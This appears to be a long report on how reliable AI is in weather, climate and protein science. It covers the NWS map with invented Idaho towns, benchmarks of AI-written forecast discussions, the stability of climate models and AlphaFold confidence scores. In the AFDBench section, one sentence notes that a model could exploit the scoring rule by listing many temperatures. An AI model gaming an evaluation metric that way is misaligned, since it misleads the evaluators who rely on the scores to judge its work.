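DeepMind's good record makes over-reliance more likely, because a forecaster who changes its track will usually make it worse. Forecasters have three hours to prepare a forecast, and copying the best model is the quickest option. But a copied forecast would no longer be a separate judgement, and it would repeat the model's occasional large errors. Before each season, the NHC reviews which models go into its consensus. Adding DeepMind would probably make the consensus more accurate, but it would also make agreement between DeepMind and the consensus less informative.

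An experiment could measure how often forecasters rely too much on AI. Season averages don't show this, since nobody records what forecasters would have predicted without AI. Forecasters would work through past storms under the usual time limit, first without the AI forecast and then with it, and some of the AI forecasts would be badly wrong. Researchers could count how often seeing the AI forecast led forecasters to correct a mistake and how often it led them to make a good forecast worse. Repeating the test with half the time would show the effect of time pressure.

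### Responsibility for warnings

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) is responsible for its official forecast, whichever model it draws on. Forecasters sign each discussion they write and give reasons that other meteorologists can examine. Caribbean governments decide on watches and warnings for their own countries, and the NHC refers people there to their national weather services for local information. A hurricane watch normally comes about 48 hours before the first tropical-storm-force winds and a warning about 36 hours before, so a late change in the forecast reduces the time people have to prepare.

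Staffing affects how carefully forecasters can review the models. The NHC issued 538 forecasts for the two ocean basins in 2025 and had three hours to prepare each one. If one forecaster has to cover two storms, the time for each is halved, and the first task they cut short will probably be looking for the reasons behind a disagreement. Even obvious faults can reach the public, as when a US weather map showed invented towns in Idaho.

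Forecasters' review of model output also depends on the people who collect observations. Cangialosi and colleagues found that track forecasts were more accurate when US coastal watches or warnings were in effect, and they credit the extra data, such as measurements from aircraft. With fewer flights, the models would start from a less accurate picture of the atmosphere, and forecasters would have less evidence to catch the resulting errors. A short-staffed centre could have a program compare each run with the previous one and with other models, so that its forecasters had more time to study the aircraft data.

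## A US weather map with invented Idaho towns

On Saturday 3 January 2026, the Missoula, Montana, office of the US National Weather Service (NWS) posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, a rural area across the state line in Idaho. The map showed a 10 per cent chance of high winds at "Orangeotild" and weaker gusts to the south, at "Whata Bod". Neither town exists. The office had used generative AI to make the base map, the background for the forecast. Press reports identified no errors in the wind forecast. The invented names were apparently published because nobody checked them, although a program could have done so in seconds.

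### From posting to deletion

The post came down on Monday, the day the Washington Post asked officials about it, according to Mellen's report for the newspaper, *‘Whata Bod’*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332* gives the date of the original post.

An NWS spokeswoman told the Post that a local office had used AI to create a base map, which "inadvertently displayed illegible city names", and that the office had quickly corrected the map and sent out updated posts. But one of the names, "Whata Bod", is readable. The correction wasn't especially quick either. The graphic forecast "gusty south winds tonight", as quoted in Tangermann's *National Weather Service Uses AI to Generate Forecasts*, so the forecast had expired by Monday. The replacement map also seemed to be AI-generated, though with fewer errors, according to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New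 Towns*.

The agency said it does not commonly use AI in material for the public but does not prohibit it. John Sokich, who worked there for 45 years, told the Post that NWS policy is to label experimental products. He thought the missing label was an oversight.

A similar map had appeared six weeks earlier. On 25 November 2025, the NWS office in Rapid City, South Dakota, posted a wind map with misspelled place names and the logo of Gemini, Google's AI model. The NWS did not confirm that AI had made it, but the logo makes this likely. The image was still online when Gizmodo reported on the Idaho map.

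### The forecast and the picture

AI drew the map, but nothing in the Post's report suggests that it produced the forecast. Gizmodo's headline mistakenly refers to "AI-Generated Weather Predictions", and Tangermann's makes the same mistake. The confusion is understandable, since the NWS's parent agency, NOAA, had launched its AI weather models only 17 days before. Those models and image generators are both neural networks, but a weather model works from the current state of the atmosphere and an image generator works from a written description, so a mistake by one is not evidence about the other.

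Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, made the same distinction to the Post. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, worries that such errors could lead people to distrust unrelated kinds of AI.

A correct forecast isn't much use on a map that people can't read. The Idaho map also contained geographical errors, and a correct wind speed shown at the wrong town misinforms the people who live there. Little was at stake with a 10 per cent chance of high winds, but a flash-flood map with the same fault could send people towards the water.

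### Why image generators garble place names

Like the Diverging Flows model, most image generators start from random noise, but they turn it into a picture that fits the user's request. In training, the network learns which patterns of colour usually appear in pictures of a given kind. It learns the lettering on maps the same way it learns the rivers and roads, and nothing in the process checks the finished lettering against a list of real towns.

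A generator usually spells common words correctly because they appear in many of its training pictures. The names of small Idaho towns appear in very few, so the generator is more likely to produce a string of letters that merely looks like a name. Small print makes the problem worse, because many generators work on a compressed version of the picture that loses fine strokes. "Orangeotild" is probably a garbled version of Grangeville, a real town on the prairie. Both names have 11 letters and differ in only five of them, though Tangermann spells the invented name "Orangeotilld".

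Newer generators spell much better, especially when the user supplies the exact words. But if the user asks only for a map of the area, the generator still has to produce the names and place them. Better spelling could make mistakes harder to notice, since a real town in the wrong place looks more convincing than "Whata Bod".

A forecaster reviewing a wind map looks at the wind, and has had little reason to proofread the labels because ordinary mapping software takes them from a database. People also tend to recognise familiar words at a glance and miss a wrong letter, especially when rushed, as they often are in an understaffed office. Wardle points out that people without training won't think to check the place names or look for a logo.

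### Matching labels and numbers

The US Geological Survey maintains an official list of American place names with their coordinates. A program could check a map against this list before publication:

1. Extract every label and number from the image with text-recognition software.
2. Look up each label among the official names in the area that the map covers.
3. Compare each number with the source forecast for that place and time.
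4. Block publication if anything fails to match.

The second step must search only the area on the map, because a nationwide search would accept a Boston label placed in the middle of Idaho. In this invented example, the source forecast gives every real town a 10 per cent chance of high winds.

| Label on the map | Chance on the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cottonwood | 10% | Passes |
| Orangeotild | 10% | Blocked, no such place |
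| Kooskia | 40% | Blocked, wrong number |
| Riggins, drawn north of Grangeville | 10% | Passes, although Riggins is to the south |

To catch the last error, the program would also have to compare each label's position with the town's coordinates. This is easy if the office knows exactly what area the image covers, but an AI-generated map may not have a consistent scale.

Text-recognition software makes mistakes too. If it misreads one label in 200 and a map has 20 labels, the chance of at least one misreading is

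1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.10.

The program would therefore hold back about one in ten correct maps, though a person could approve each one in seconds. Accepting nearly correct names would reduce these false alarms but also let through misspellings like those on the Rapid City map.

The check would miss a wrong colour, a wind arrow pointing the wrong way, a town left off the map or any error already in the source forecast. It also wouldn't show whether a graphic makes meteorological sense. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot-made graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. The graphic was not meteorologically accurate, Laura Myers of the University of Alabama told Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* A rule against showing any hazard that the official forecast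 doesn't mention might have prevented this error, which correct spelling would not have.

A better solution is to have mapping software, rather than the image generator, add names and numbers from a database. This is a hard constraint, like the final layer that stops ECMWF's AIFS from predicting negative rain, and it makes an invented town impossible. The background could still contain a false river or border, so the software should draw those as well and the generator should be used for little except decoration.

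### Forecast discussions written by AI

Language models can make the same kind of mistake in words, where it is harder to check. Weather services have begun to explore these models. *The promising potential of vision language models* (Chantrill-Cheyette, Couch and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at the Met Office to write the Shipping Forecast, a bulletin for sailors, directly from weather data, using a model that takes in images and produces text.

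The largest test so far is *SynopticBench* (Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal, 2026), from the University of Virginia. It pairs 1,367,041 Area Forecast Discussions, in which NWS forecasters explain the expected weather for their area, with images of forecasts from the GFS, NOAA's physics-based model. Each image shows average temperature, wind and 500 hPa height over the next two days, with a yellow box around the area that the model being tested has to describe.

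The researchers tested four openly available models, before and after fine-tuning them on data from 2016 to 2022, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test cases came from 2024 and 2025. For comparison, they scored a real discussion picked at random from the same office and month in an earlier year. This "climatology" text reflects the area's usual weather but contains no information about the forecast.

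Common measures of text quality count the words that two texts share, so they can miss a serious error. For Columbia, South Carolina, one model described a trough (low pressure) over the south-eastern United States when the forecasters had described a ridge (high pressure). That description scored about the same as a correct description of high pressure near Tucson, Arizona.

Higgins and colleagues therefore devised a score called SPACE, which finds each mention of high or low pressure and the place that goes with it. A mention matches if the other text puts the same kind of system in the same or a related place. The score is

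SPACE = coverage × match score.

Coverage is the share of all mentions, in both texts, that have a match. The match score compares the balance of lows and highs among the matched mentions:

match score = 1 − |L₁/(L₁ + H₁) − L₂/(L₂ + H₂)|,

where L and H are the numbers of lows and highs, 1 is the AI text and 2 is the forecaster's. Suppose the forecaster describes a high over Georgia and a low over Texas, while the AI text has a high over the Southeast and a low over Maine. The highs match and the lows don't, so coverage is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. All the matched mentions are highs, which makes the match score 1 and SPACE 0.5. The trough over South Carolina scored 0.

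| Text | SPACE, one area | SPACE, all areas together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Climatology | 0.20 | 0.68 |

For a single area, Gemini's descriptions of the actual forecast scored no better than old discussions picked at random. The fine-tuned models scored higher, and Qwen did best. When the researchers pooled the texts for all areas, no model beat the old discussions. The fine-tuned models had more trouble with location than with telling highs from lows. Their match scores were about 0.66, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, but their coverage was below 0.4.

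A score of 0.26 doesn't mean that 74 per cent of the text was wrong, because a model also loses points for mentioning a real weather system that the forecaster left out. The researchers did not score a second human forecaster describing the same weather, so it is hard to know what a good score would be. The prompt printed in the paper also misidentifies the temperature shading on the images as rainfall. Fine-tuned models could learn to work around this error, but it may have lowered Gemini's score.

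In an interview with UVA Research News' *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (2026), Higgins stresses that a model has to put the right features in the right place, and that plausible language is not enough. SPACE tests only one kind of feature at a time. The South Carolina text also mentioned an inch of snow, which the model could not have seen in the image, but the error did not affect the text's score. A program that matched numbers with the source forecast would have flagged the snow but missed the trough, so it would be useful to run both checks.

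### When the right number means the wrong thing

Matching numbers is harder in a paragraph than on a map, because the program has to work out what each number refers to. In *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) collected forecast discussions from 13 NWS offices, used 11 of the offices for training, and tested AI-written discussions for the other two, Boston and Morristown, Tennessee. One measure is the share of two- and three-digit numbers in the forecaster's text that also appear in the AI text. A discussion in the training data, from Des Moines, Iowa, forecasts gusts of 30 to 40 mph and highs of about 40 to 50 °F. An AI text that swapped the two ranges would score as well as one that got them right. So would a text with all the right numbers and a hundred invented ones, because the measure doesn't penalize extra numbers.

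All the models scored about 14 per cent, largely because they received a forecast for a single time while the forecasters wrote about several days. The score therefore doesn't mean that 86 per cent of the AI's numbers were false.

Another measure compares the text with the model's own input. Part of it checks whether any number in the text is within 3 °F of the input temperature. A text that forecasts 40 °F when the input is 68 °F would pass this check if it also mentioned 70 per cent humidity. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit a similar rule in its training by listing many temperatures. They also note that no human experts evaluated the texts.

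A stricter program would compare each number with the source, along with the quantity, place and time it refers to. Developers could also have the language model leave blanks, such as one for tonight's low in Des Moines, and let ordinary software fill them in from the forecast. The numbers would then match the forecast, but the model could still make mistakes in the wording, such as calling a ridge a trough.

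### Rules since the incident

The National Weather Service (NWS) does not appear to have published a new rule on AI images since January. Its directive on staff roles and responsibilities, *Social Media* (2023), is more than two years older than the Idaho map. Some NWS staff do disclose their use of AI. *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) opens with a note that generative AI helped produce the text and that people reviewed all of its contributions.

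Other US agencies have formal rules on AI. NASA requires employees to identify AI-generated media with a label, a watermark or information embedded in the file. *National Guard Bureau publishes AI guidance for public affairs operations* (Peck, 2026) describes a memo of 20 July 2026 that allows public affairs staff to use AI but keeps them responsible for accuracy. A label would have told readers that the Idaho map was AI-generated, but it would not have corrected the invented town names.

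Bans may not work well either. Most emergency management agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, according to Bittle, but experts believe it is already widely used in state and local offices. An agency that checks every graphic before publication would catch some errors whether or not staff admitted to using AI.

The NWS also uses AI to translate forecasts and warnings. Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) reports that Spanish alerts to mobile phones use prewritten templates instead, because phone networks support only certain characters. The templates also prevent a language model from inventing anything in the most urgent messages, although that was not their purpose.

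## AI climate models run for decades

AI climate models are neural networks that simulate the atmosphere for years or decades at a time. Nobody can check a simulation of the climate in 2080 against observations, so researchers have to judge these models by other means. ACE2, one of the best known, ran for 1,000 simulated years without breaking down and closely followed the warming of the past 80 years. But when researchers made the sea 2 or 4 °C warmer in a later version, the land became colder, which is physically implausible.

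### Seventy-three thousand steps

A climate simulation has to get the statistics of the weather right, such as average rainfall, the number of storms and the long-term trend in temperature. A weather forecast has to get particular days right, but that isn't possible decades ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic.

Most AI climate models advance in six-hour steps. A ten-day forecast takes 40 of them, whereas 50 years take

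4 × 365.25 × 50 ≈ 73,000.

Suppose each step makes the air 0.0001 °C too warm and nothing corrects the error. After ten days the air is 0.004 °C too warm, which is too small to notice, but after 50 years, or 73,000 steps, it is 7.3 °C too warm. If each error were equally likely to be warm or cold, the errors would largely cancel, and the typical total after 50 years would be 0.0001 × √73,000, or about 0.03 °C. The dangerous errors are therefore the ones that always go in the same direction, like GraphCast's steady loss of dry air. If GraphCast kept losing air at the rate it does over ten days, it would lose more than half the atmosphere in 50 years, though it breaks down long before that.

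Developers usually train these models on forecasts of a few hours or days. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, points out that a smaller error at that range does not guarantee a better climate simulation. ACE2's developers therefore ran eight five-year simulations after each round of training and kept the version with the smallest long-term errors. They also trained the network four times on output from a physics-based model, changing only the random starting weights. One of the four resulting models was much worse than the others at following global temperature from year to year.

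### A thousand stable years

*ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI with a grid spacing of about 110 km and eight layers of air. The model simulates only the atmosphere and receives the sea-surface temperature, sea-ice extent and carbon dioxide (CO₂) concentration as inputs at every step. It simulates about 1,500 years a day on one graphics processor, so 50 years take about 48 minutes.

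The researchers started ACE2 in January 1940 and ran it to the end of 2020, about 118,000 steps. They compared its global average temperature for each year with ERA5 using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared departures of ERA5 from its own average).

ACE2 scored 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match, while two runs of SHiELD, a physics-based model, scored 0.97 against each other. ACE2's score is good, but the input contained much of the answer, because air near the sea surface stays close to the temperature of the water. ACE2 also reproduced where tropical cyclones form and how rainfall shifts during El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. However, it produced about 28 per cent more tropical cyclones than ERA5 contains.

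Most of the 81 years were in the training data. The researchers held out 2001 to 2010, and ACE2 did about as well on that decade as on the rest. But the training data included the cooler years before and the warmer years after, so this test could not show how the model would perform in a climate warmer than any it was trained on.

Every year of the 1,000-year run used the sea temperatures and CO₂ of an average year between 1990 and 2020. The amount of water in the air did not drift, and the seasons kept the same strength throughout. The run is strong evidence that ACE2 is stable in today's climate, but it did not test a warmer one.

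NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid of physics and AI, was less reliable at first. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues started 37 forty-year simulations from different days in 1980, and 22 reached the end. All 22 followed the observed warming trend. They also had smaller temperature errors at about 1.5 km above sea level than 22 simulations by physics-based models, though NeuralGCM, unlike those models, had learned from ERA5.

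Leaving out the 15 failed runs is reasonable if they failed at random. If runs were more likely to fail in hot or stormy conditions, the remaining runs would make the climate look too mild.

A later version, described in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024), completed all but one of its 732 runs, each 22 years long. If the risk of failure is the same every year, the first version failed at a rate of about 1.3 per cent a year and the later one at about 0.006 per cent.

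### How long runs break down

Kochkov and colleagues followed one failure day by day in a finer-grid version of NeuralGCM. The temperature map looked realistic on day 388, but on day 389 the air near the surface was warming and cooling far too sharply over one part of the southern Indian Ocean. By day 392 the disturbance had spread throughout the ocean.

Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time because they grow exponentially. Suppose a false warm spot of 0.01 °C doubles every three days. After 15 days, the length of an ordinary forecast, it is 0.32 °C and easy to miss, but after 30 days it is about 10 °C.

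In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for two years each. They looked for exponential growth in the highest and lowest values anywhere on the globe, which they call blow-up. They also checked whether the planet-wide pattern still followed the seasons. The table gives their results for near-surface air temperature.

| Model | Days until blow-up | Days until it lost the seasons |
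|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None in 730 | None in 730 |
| SFNO | None in 730 | None in 730 |
| DLESyM | None in 730 | None in 730 |
| Pangu-Weather | None in 730 | 181 |
| FuXi | 431 | 185 |
| GraphCast | 360 | 228 |
| GenCast | 76 | 96 |
| AIFS | 41 | 599 |
| FourCastNet | 8 | 60 |

Most of these are weather models, so a failure after a year is no reason to distrust their forecasts for next week. Pangu-Weather never blew up, but its simulated weather eventually stopped changing. AIFS blew up after 41 days but still followed the seasons for more than a year, because the fault was local and the seasonal test measures only very large patterns. AIFS would also have passed a check on global averages.

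GraphCast and AIFS first developed too much energy in small features, and the problem then spread to larger ones. The researchers tested this by adding random noise to the starting state. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and then produced realistic weather, while GraphCast's error grew exponentially. Aurora also recovered when its starting state was a picture of a cat. This suggests that Aurora is stable, but it also means that realistic output from Aurora is not evidence that its input made sense.

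Realistic seasons are weak evidence too. Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS the weather of 1 January with the date 1 June, and within days both models' forecasts had shifted to June weather. The models follow the date they are given, so their seasons will look right even if they have learned little about why summers are warm.

Researchers disagree about the underlying cause of these breakdowns. Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, blame spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn large patterns and ignore small ones. They call this the universal cause and report hundreds of years of stable simulation with their remedy. Lehmann and colleagues object that the remedy has been shown to work only on a coarse grid with daily steps. They changed features of a small version of Aurora one at a time,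 including the grid and step length, and none of the changes made it blow up. DLESyM, which has almost no fine detail, was also stable. So missing detail alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause a breakdown, and how a model responds to small errors probably matters more.

Their measures also fail to detect some errors. GraphCast's surface winds contained false patterns that were visible on the maps but covered too small an area to affect the energy figures.

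### Conservation corrections and physics-based cores

The first version of ACE had a global average surface pressure that drifted unrealistically. ACE2 prevents this with a correction after every step. The program calculates D, the global average pressure due to dry air, before and after the step, and adjusts the pressure p everywhere:

p′ = p − (D_after − D_before).

If the network adds 0.01 hPa in one step, the program subtracts 0.01 hPa at every grid point. Without this correction, the same error at every step would add 730 hPa in 50 years, about three-quarters of the real atmosphere's surface pressure.

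A second correction balances the water. Rain must equal evaporation minus any increase in the water held by the air. Suppose evaporation averages 3.0 mm a day and the air gains 0.1 mm, so 2.9 mm must fall. If the network predicts 2.8 mm, the program multiplies the rain everywhere by 2.9/2.8, an increase of 3.6 per cent. Like ECMWF's limits on rainfall, these corrections also apply during training, so the network learns to work with them.

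The corrections prevent any global gain or loss of air or water, apart from rounding. They don't put the rain in the right place, and the second correction changes rainfall even where the network had it right. ACE2 also does not conserve energy. Its developers enlarged the network and changed the training data when they added the corrections, so a comparison with the first version can't show how much the corrections contributed to ACE2's stability.

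The evidence that a physics-based core keeps long runs stable is mixed. NeuralGCM's core keeps the large-scale motion of the air consistent with the equations, but 15 of the model's 37 long runs still failed, while ACE2 ran for 1,000 years without such a core. The evidence that longer training forecasts improve stability is clearer, because Kochkov and colleagues changed only the forecast length. A NeuralGCM trained on forecasts of up to 12 hours was much less stable than the standard version, and one trained on one-hour forecasts failed within a few days. But ACE2 is stable after training on 12-hour forecasts, so this result may not apply to other designs.

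### Warmer seas, colder land

ACE2's developers tested whether the model had learned the right cause of warming. They used the version trained on SHiELD, let the sea warm as it did in reality, and held CO₂ at its 1940 level of 307 parts per million. As physics predicts, the upper atmosphere stopped cooling. But much of the warming near the surface also disappeared, mainly over land at high latitudes, even though the warmer sea and shrinking ice should have caused most of that warming.

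Sea temperature and CO₂ rose together throughout the training data, so the network could not learn to separate their effects. It reproduced the historical warming partly for the wrong reason, and comparing its output with the past climate could not have revealed this because the two had always changed together.

The largest comparison so far is AIMIP, in which six groups ran eight AI models under common rules. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol. Developers trained their models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and kept 2015 to 2024, a warmer decade, for testing. They could not use CO₂ as an input, because it rises so steadily that a network can use it to tell the date and memorise when each El Niño happened. The groups also ran their models with the sea 2 and 4 °C warmer everywhere.

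Nobody has observed such a world, so the researchers compared the results with CM4, a physics-based model. When the sea warms, land should warm even more, largely because the air over land is drier.

| AI model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land when the sea is warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | More accurate | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | More accurate | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | More accurate | Warms, without the extra warming |
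| ACE2.1 | Less accurate | Cools |
| cBottle | Less accurate | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | Less accurate | Cools |

All the models had reproduced the effects of El Niño reasonably well, and most had smaller average errors than CM4 on the historical climate. A simple check that land does not cool when every sea warms would have caught the last three.

NeuralGCM-HRD improves on NeuralGCM's 2023 results. The earlier model had some sensible responses to seas 1 or 2 °C warmer, but at 4 °C its response departed from what physics predicts, and the simulated climate drifted. The newer version differs in several ways, so it is hard to say which change helped. DLESyM, a pure neural network, did about as well, so a physics-based core is evidently not essential.

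Part of the difference may come from how developers fill in sea temperature over land, where it has no value. For ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5, they used a constant and didn't change it when they warmed the sea, which produced a contrast between land and sea values that was absent from the networks' training data. DLESyM's developers filled the land with values from the nearest seas and warmed those as well, which may have helped the model warm the land. This can't be the whole explanation, because ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM-HRD needed no filling and gave opposite results.

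Henn and colleagues attribute ACE2.1's weak historical trend to the ban on CO₂ as an input, since the earlier ACE2 followed the trend well. That makes the comparison somewhat unfair to ACE2. But allowing CO₂ would bring back the problem from the 1940 test, in which the model relied on CO₂ for warming that the sea should have caused. They also caution that a model's poor response to a sea 4 °C warmer may not show how useful it is near today's climate, such as in seasonal forecasts.

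### When AI models agree about the past

*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compares five AIMIP models with five physics-based ones. For monthly land temperatures between 1979 and 2014, the standard deviation across models was about 0.9 °C for the AI models and 1.5 °C for the physics-based ones. The AI models all learned the same seasons from ERA5, so their closeness is not independent confirmation. With the sea 2 °C warmer, the standard deviation across the AI models grew to about 1.2 °C. This wider spread was a useful warning, though including cBottle and MD-1.5, which the main comparison left out, would have added two more models in which the land cools, as it does in ACE2.1.

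The AI models also produced milder extremes than the physics-based models, in which the temperature threshold for the hottest 1 per cent of months was more than 1 °C higher. Compared with ERA5, the AI models varied too little and the physics-based models varied too much, by a larger margin. Someone planning for heatwaves would therefore tend to underestimate the danger with the AI models and overestimate it with the physics-based ones.

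### Tests that stand in for the future

Holding out the warmest years is the only one of these tests that uses real observations of a warmer climate. It seemed useful in AIMIP, where the three models that did worse on 2015 to 2024 were the same three that simulated cooling over land, but with so few models this could be chance. ArchesWeather passed and still missed the extra warming over land, so passing shows only that a model can extrapolate slightly beyond its training data.

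Researchers can widen the gap by training on older data. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) compares networks trained on data from 1979 to 1988 and tested on 2019 to 2025 with networks trained on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one. The seasonal test was a good guide to performance on the later years in regions where the climate had changed strongly enough, and a poor one elsewhere. It needs few resources and no future data. But summer is warm because of stronger sunlight and longer days, so a network could pass by learning the effect of sunlight and still get the effect of greenhouse gases wrong.

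Researchers can use a physics-based model's simulations in place of future observations, which don't exist yet. They train a network on the model's simulation of one climate, then compare the network's output with the model's simulation of another. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) applies this method to an AI ocean model and the climate of 6,000 years ago. The AI model reproduced the large-scale patterns and the seasons but had trouble with interactions deep in the ocean. Further training that lowered its squared error did not always improve these results. The test was fairly easy because the earlier climate differed from the training climate mainly in its patterns and rarely required values far outside the training data.

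For the atmosphere, *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) tests networks against physics-based simulations in which the sea is 4 °C warmer. A network that passes such a test agrees with the physics-based model, including any mistakes that model makes about clouds or rain. Using several physics-based models reduces the risk of accepting one model's mistakes, but the models share some assumptions.

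The test with 1940 CO₂ showed that changing one cause at a time is the best way to find out whether a model is right for the right reason. Watt-Meyer and colleagues had no SHiELD simulation with fixed CO₂ to compare the test with. They suggest running some and adding them to the training data, so that the data includes cases where sea temperature and CO₂ vary separately. They do not expect the current ACE2 to simulate a doubling of CO₂ properly, and plan to train it on simulations with a wider range of concentrations.

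The 2026 review of AI climate models says good performance on the historical climate is necessary but not sufficient, and that tests should include how much the Earth eventually warms when CO₂ doubles. The AIMIP models could not be tested this way because AIMIP supplied the sea temperature as an input and did not allow CO₂ as one. Henn and colleagues say later phases of AIMIP may include AI models of the atmosphere and ocean that run together, once these are more mature.

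## Protein structures predicted with a confidence score

Biologists can check a predicted protein structure in the laboratory, while climate researchers must wait decades to check a prediction. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape and gives each part of the prediction a confidence score. The scores are useful, but when researchers compared predictions with X-ray data, about 10 per cent of the positions in the highest confidence band were wrong by more than 2 ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. Newer models also predict how a drug sits in a protein, but they often leave the drug in the same place after researchers alter the protein so that the drug should no longer fit.

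### Scores for each residue and between parts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that usually folds into a particular shape. Each residue has a piece of the backbone and a side chain that sticks out from it. AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence of residues. It was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) reports that predictions are now available for 200 million sequences.

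Each residue has a confidence score from 0 to 100 called the pLDDT, or predicted local distance difference test. It estimates how the residue would score on the actual test, which requires the real structure. The test takes the distances from a residue to its neighbours, usually those within 15 Å, and finds the share that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The test score is the average of the four shares. For example, if a residue has four neighbours and the predicted distances to them are wrong by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 Å, the shares are 25%, 50%, 75% and 75%, and the score is about 56.

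| Tolerance | Distances within it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Å | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 1 Å | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 2 Å | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 4 Å | 3 of 4 | 75% |

The average is about 56. Nobody knows the real distances in a new protein, so AlphaFold estimates the score, which it learned to do from proteins with known structures.

*pLDDT*, a training page from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the predictions, explains the four score bands. Above 90, the backbone and side chains are typically both accurate. From 70 to 90, the backbone is usually right, but some side chains are misplaced. Scores of 50 to 70 are low, and those below 50 are very low. A score of 90 does not mean a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the bands have no guaranteed error rate like the one conformal prediction provides. UCSF RBVI's *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring* discourages use of the database's colours, which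 mark the bands, because they make a residue scoring just above 70 look much more reliable than one just below.

A low score alone doesn't show whether the region is disordered, with no fixed shape to predict, or whether AlphaFold lacked the information to predict its shape. A high score can also mislead. AlphaFold 2 predicts a helix in the human protein 4E-BP2 with high confidence, but the protein takes that shape only when bound to a partner, and the bound structure was in the training data.

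The pLDDT is also of little use for judging how distant parts of a protein fit together. For that, AlphaFold gives a second score, the predicted aligned error (PAE). EMBL-EBI's *PAE* defines it as the expected error in the position of residue X, in ångströms, if the predicted and real structures were lined up on residue Y. In an invented example, a flexible linker joins two compact parts, called domains, and every residue in both has a pLDDT above 90.

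| Structures lined up on | Expected error in domain A | Expected error in domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 2 Å | 27 Å |
| Domain B | 26 Å | 2 Å |

Each domain is reliable on its own, but their relative position is unknown. Suppose the real domain B is turned by 60 degrees about the linker. A residue 40 Å from the hinge is then

2 × 40 × sin 30° = 40 Å

from its predicted place. Distances within domain B haven't changed at all, so its pLDDT can be both high and correct.

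The displayed structure shows one definite arrangement of a protein's domains even when confidence in that arrangement is low. In EMBL-EBI's example, the human protein MDC1, two domains appear close together, but the predicted aligned error (PAE) shows that their placement is essentially random. Google DeepMind (2021) advises against interpreting the relative positions of domains when the PAE between them is consistently high.

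The way software displays the PAE also matters. UCSF RBVI's *AlphaFold Error Estimates* describes a DNA topoisomerase, an enzyme made of two identical chains, for which the default colouring wrongly suggested that each chain had the correct fold. A stricter threshold showed the uncertainty.

### Comparison with X-ray data

To determine a structure by crystallography, scientists fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and calculate a map of its electron density, which shows where the atoms are. They then build a model that fits the map and deposit it in the Protein Data Bank. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold predictions with 102 high-quality maps. They had used AlphaFold's predictions instead of the deposited models to calculate the maps, so any bias would probably have favoured AlphaFold.

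The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the deposited models. Some predictions were slightly bent or had a domain in the wrong place. Correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.67, so smaller errors accounted for much of the gap. The table shows how far the predicted backbone positions were from those in the deposited models.

| pLDDT | Median error | Share wrong by more than 2 Å |
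|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score clearly separates better predictions from worse ones. But in a protein of 300 residues that all score above 90, about 30 on average would be misplaced by more than 2 Å. The last row shows that real flexibility could account for some of these. Others may belong to a well-predicted domain that is in the wrong position, an error pLDDT is not meant to detect.

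The researchers avoided that problem when testing side chains by moving each predicted side chain onto the real backbone before comparing it with the map. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20 per cent of the side chains differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7 per cent of the total clearly contradicted the X-ray data. For pairs of crystals the figures were 6 and 2 per cent. Residues that biologists care about did no better, since 53 of the 733 that the original publications mentioned by name (also 7 per cent) contradicted the data.

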